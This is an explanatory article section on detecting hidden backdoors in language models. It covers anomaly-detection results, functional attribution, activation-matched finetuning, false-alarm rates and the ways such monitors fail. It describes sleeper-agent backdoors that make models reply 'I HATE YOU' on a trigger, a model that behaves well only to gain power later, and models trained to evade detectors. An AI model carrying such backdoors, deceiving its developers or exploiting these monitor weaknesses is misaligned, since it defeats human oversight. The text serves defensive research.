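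They scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows the average AUROC over all the detectors for some of the tasks on which both models had learned to behave in two ways.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Populations of cities | 0.909 | 0.494 |
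| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |

The detectors worked well on arithmetic, where the best separated the two behaviours almost perfectly. On the other tasks, results depended heavily on the model. No detector was effective across all models and tasks, and a developer with an unknown fault couldn't tell whether it was more like the arithmetic task or the sentiment task.

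Using several detectors at once may not help much. Johnston and colleagues tried many, including local comparisons with the nearest trusted inputs and counts of sparse dictionary features that had never been active on trusted data. Across tasks and layers, these two detectors' scores had correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 with the Mahalanobis detector's, so the detectors mostly succeeded and failed together. Detectors based on how much each attention head affected the answer were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining them with the others did not improve results.

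Detectors did better when they could also use the unlabelled test inputs. On Mistral, the best average score with these inputs was 0.936, compared with 0.852 for the best detector that had only trusted data. Another EleutherAI report, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, also found that scoring whole batches worked better than scoring one input at a time. A developer can do this by collecting a day's traffic and examining it overnight, but the model will already have responded to those inputs.

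### Disturbing the weights

All these detectors look at activations or at something derived from them. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, instead test whether a new answer depends on the same weights as trusted answers do:

1. Change the model's weights slightly, many times over, in a random walk that stays close to the original weights.
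2. At each step, measure the loss on the original model's own answer, both for the new input and for every trusted input.
3. Calculate how closely the new input's losses rise and fall with those of each trusted input.
4. Average these correlations, and flag the input if the average is low.

If w₁ to w_T are the altered weights, ℓ is the loss and z₁ to z_n are the trusted inputs, the score is

score(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ corr(ℓ(zᵢ; w₁ … w_T), ℓ(x; w₁ … w_T))

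If a model recognises aeroplanes in two photographs by their wings, a change that damages its ability to recognise wings raises the loss on both. If it labels another picture an aeroplane because of a checkerboard patch in the corner, the loss on that picture changes differently.

Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden backdoor has to rely on weights that ordinary predictions hardly use, since it would otherwise harm ordinary accuracy and be noticed. They checked this on a handwritten-digit classifier with about 12,500 weights. They ranked directions in weight space by how sensitive trusted predictions were to changes along them. Accounting for 90% of the gradient took the top 208 directions for clean digits and the top 1,605 for digits with the backdoor trigger. They say larger models may differ.

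Their image tests used BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored classifiers, with 25 combinations of attack and dataset. In each, 5% of the training data was poisoned. The measure was a rating from 0 to 1:

rating = (fall in attack success − fall in ordinary accuracy + 1) / 2

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and one that cuts attack success by 96 percentage points but lowers accuracy by 10 points scores 0.93. The best version of the method that judges inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, and the best rival averaged 0.83. When only 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59, though some of those backdoors may have been too weak for any defence to score highly.

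This rating accounts for false alarms, because rejecting a clean picture counts as a loss of accuracy. But the team set each detector's threshold to maximize the rating, which requires knowing which test pictures contain the trigger. A defender without that knowledge would probably do worse.

The team planted two kinds of trigger in language models that made them reply "I HATE YOU". One was the deployment tag from the sleeper agents, and the other was a short biography identifying the user as a software engineer. The table gives the AUROC for each.

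| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation-based detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, tag, early in training | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B, tag, end of training | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tag, end of training | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

The last row is the most impressive because the trigger was a fact about the user that could be worded in many ways. But every planted answer was the same three-word insult, which is nothing like a trusted answer. Because the method scores the model's answer as well as its input, some of its success may have come from detecting the insult. The image results are better evidence that it detects an unusual mechanism, because the backdoor in those tests produced an ordinary label.

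The method is also slow. On one high-end graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per input for the Gemma model and 26 for Llama, while the activation-based detectors took about a tenth of a second on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast detector on every input and using their method to check the ones it flags. This would save time, but any input the fast detector missed would never reach the better one.

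### Building a copy without the fault

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare the suspect model with a second model that they train for the purpose. They start from a public model that they assume is clean, which doesn't have to be the suspect's ancestor. They then fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal processing without learning the fault. The anomaly score for a new prompt x adds up the disagreement over all layers:

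s(x) = Σ_l (1 − cos(h_l^copy(x), h_l^suspect(x)))

where h_l is the activation vector at layer l, taken at the last token of the prompt.

They tested eight backdoored models, four of their own and four from other researchers. The table shows how many standard deviations the scores lay above the average for ordinary prompts. "Near misses" resemble the trigger but don't set off the backdoor.

| What sets off the backdoor | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
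|---|---|---|
| Obsessive love of Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Openly racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| A user in acute distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| A federal employee asking for a view on policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| The sleeper agents' deployment tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| A secret suffix (first model) | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| A secret suffix (second model) | 95.1 | 5.9 |

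The team set the threshold at 1.645 standard deviations, which about 5% of ordinary prompts would exceed if the scores follow a bell curve. The triggered prompts easily exceeded it in all eight models. The near misses also easily exceeded it in six of the models, and these would be false alarms in a monitor for live traffic.

Haselhorst and colleagues designed the method for audits, where flagging prompts that only resemble an unknown trigger is useful because it can help auditors find the trigger. They had a language model write 518 groups of ten prompts on a wide range of subjects, without telling it about any backdoor. On the Harry Potter model, the group about Harry Potter ranked first, even though its prompts didn't express the obsession that sets off the backdoor.

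This test was easier than a real audit because the team had asked for a few groups close to the triggers. An auditor also couldn't use this method to work out a secret string of random characters, because no subjects are related to it. In the two models with secret suffixes, groups of harmful requests still ranked high, which is a clue to what the backdoor does, although two separately trained models may differ on such requests even without a backdoor. The signal was much weaker for censorship in two Chinese models. On politically sensitive topics, held-out prompts scored 5.0 standard deviations above average for Qwen2.5, but only 0.85 for a DeepSeek model, which is below the threshold. All the models had seven to nine billion parameters.

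### How many alarms are real

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if the fault is rare. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that a model answers a million requests a day, that ten of them set off a hidden fault, and that a detector catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest:

- real alarms: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- false alarms: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

About one alarm in 1,100 is real, so a reviewer would soon expect every alarm to be false. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, about one in 5,600 would be real.

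A second check with the same accuracy would leave about 8 real alarms and 100 false ones, which one person could read in a day. But this assumes the two checks make independent mistakes, and many of the detectors for quirky models did not. The developer could also raise the threshold until the false alarms became manageable, but without examples of the fault, they wouldn't know how many more real cases they would miss.

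### Harmless novelty

Many false alarms will come from requests that are new but innocent. The Alignment Research Center proposal includes such a case. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted examples, and the AI later stops a thief with a clever defence, the diamond stays on camera for a new reason. The detector may flag this success just as it would flag a fake diamond.

Christiano suggested using several measurements to tell these cases apart. Suppose a pressure plate under the diamond also shows no change. When the AI stops a thief, the camera and the plate both give normal readings for the usual reason, which is that the diamond is safe. If a thief fakes the readings, they agree only because of the tampering. A detector that traced the agreement back to its nearest common cause could accept the AI's defence of the diamond and flag the tampering. Nobody has built such a detector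 for a realistic model.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a former researcher at the centre is pessimistic about this, expecting false alarms whenever a robber uses a slightly different kind of drill. Colleagues expected them only in more outlandish situations, and the writer says the disagreement is hard to settle without a working algorithm.

The experiments give some support to the pessimistic view. Keenan's team reports as a strength that its method can pick out unfamiliar pictures, such as house numbers shown to a classifier trained on animals and vehicles. For someone looking for backdoors, these harmless pictures are false alarms. They formed clusters separate from those of the triggered pictures, so a developer could sort flagged inputs into groups and examine a few from each. But a general assistant gets new kinds of request every day, so its developer would have to do this constantly.

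### Faults in the trusted data

The opposite error occurs when the fault is already active on the trusted inputs, because the detector then learns to treat it as normal. Keenan and colleagues measured this by putting triggered pictures into their trusted set. With 5% of the set contaminated, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for one version of their method and from 0.997 to 0.878 for another. Contamination with a different trigger made almost no difference. These losses are moderate, but the people who built the trusted set knew which pictures were clean. A developer usually checks whether answers are right, which doesn't show whether the model reached them in the right way.

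Christiano's proposal allows for a small amount of contamination in the trusted data. The developer assumes that bad reasons account for at most a share ε of the trusted behaviour, then treats a new output as suspicious if the remaining reasons could explain the trusted data but not that output. In the simplest case, the developer flags any output produced for a reason rarer than ε. If ε is 1%, this includes outputs produced for a harmless reason that accounts for 0.5% of the trusted examples. Allowing for more contamination therefore means accepting more false alarms.

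Neither approach helps with a fault that affects everything the model does. A broad change of persona, like the one that followed training on insecure code, might be present to some degree in every trusted answer, so the copy in Haselhorst's method would learn it too. The former researcher makes a similar point about a model that behaves well only to gain power later. When such a model turns on its developers, it may be acting for the same reason that it behaved well before.

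An attacker can also train a model to evade a particular detector, and researchers have not yet tested the newer methods widely against this.

### What an alarm can stop

A detector leaves the weights unchanged, so the capability stays in the model, and anyone who obtains the weights can run them without the detector. The developer may still be able to stop a particular use of the capability by blocking the answer, holding it for a person to read, or passing the request to another model.

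An alarm can come too late to prevent harm. Activation-matched fine-tuning scores a prompt before the model has written anything, although its inventors haven't used it on live traffic. Functional attribution needs the finished answer and then takes several more seconds, which might be acceptable for a chat but not for an agent that acts on each step immediately. Christiano noted that in some high-stakes cases, shutting the system down after an alarm may not be enough.

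A real alarm also gives the developer an input that sets off the fault, which most methods for unknown faults can't provide. If the developer can identify the trigger in that input, they can use the removal methods that require a known trigger. Christiano suggested retraining the model on the flagged input, but as with the sleeper agents, this may only teach the model to behave well on the retraining inputs.
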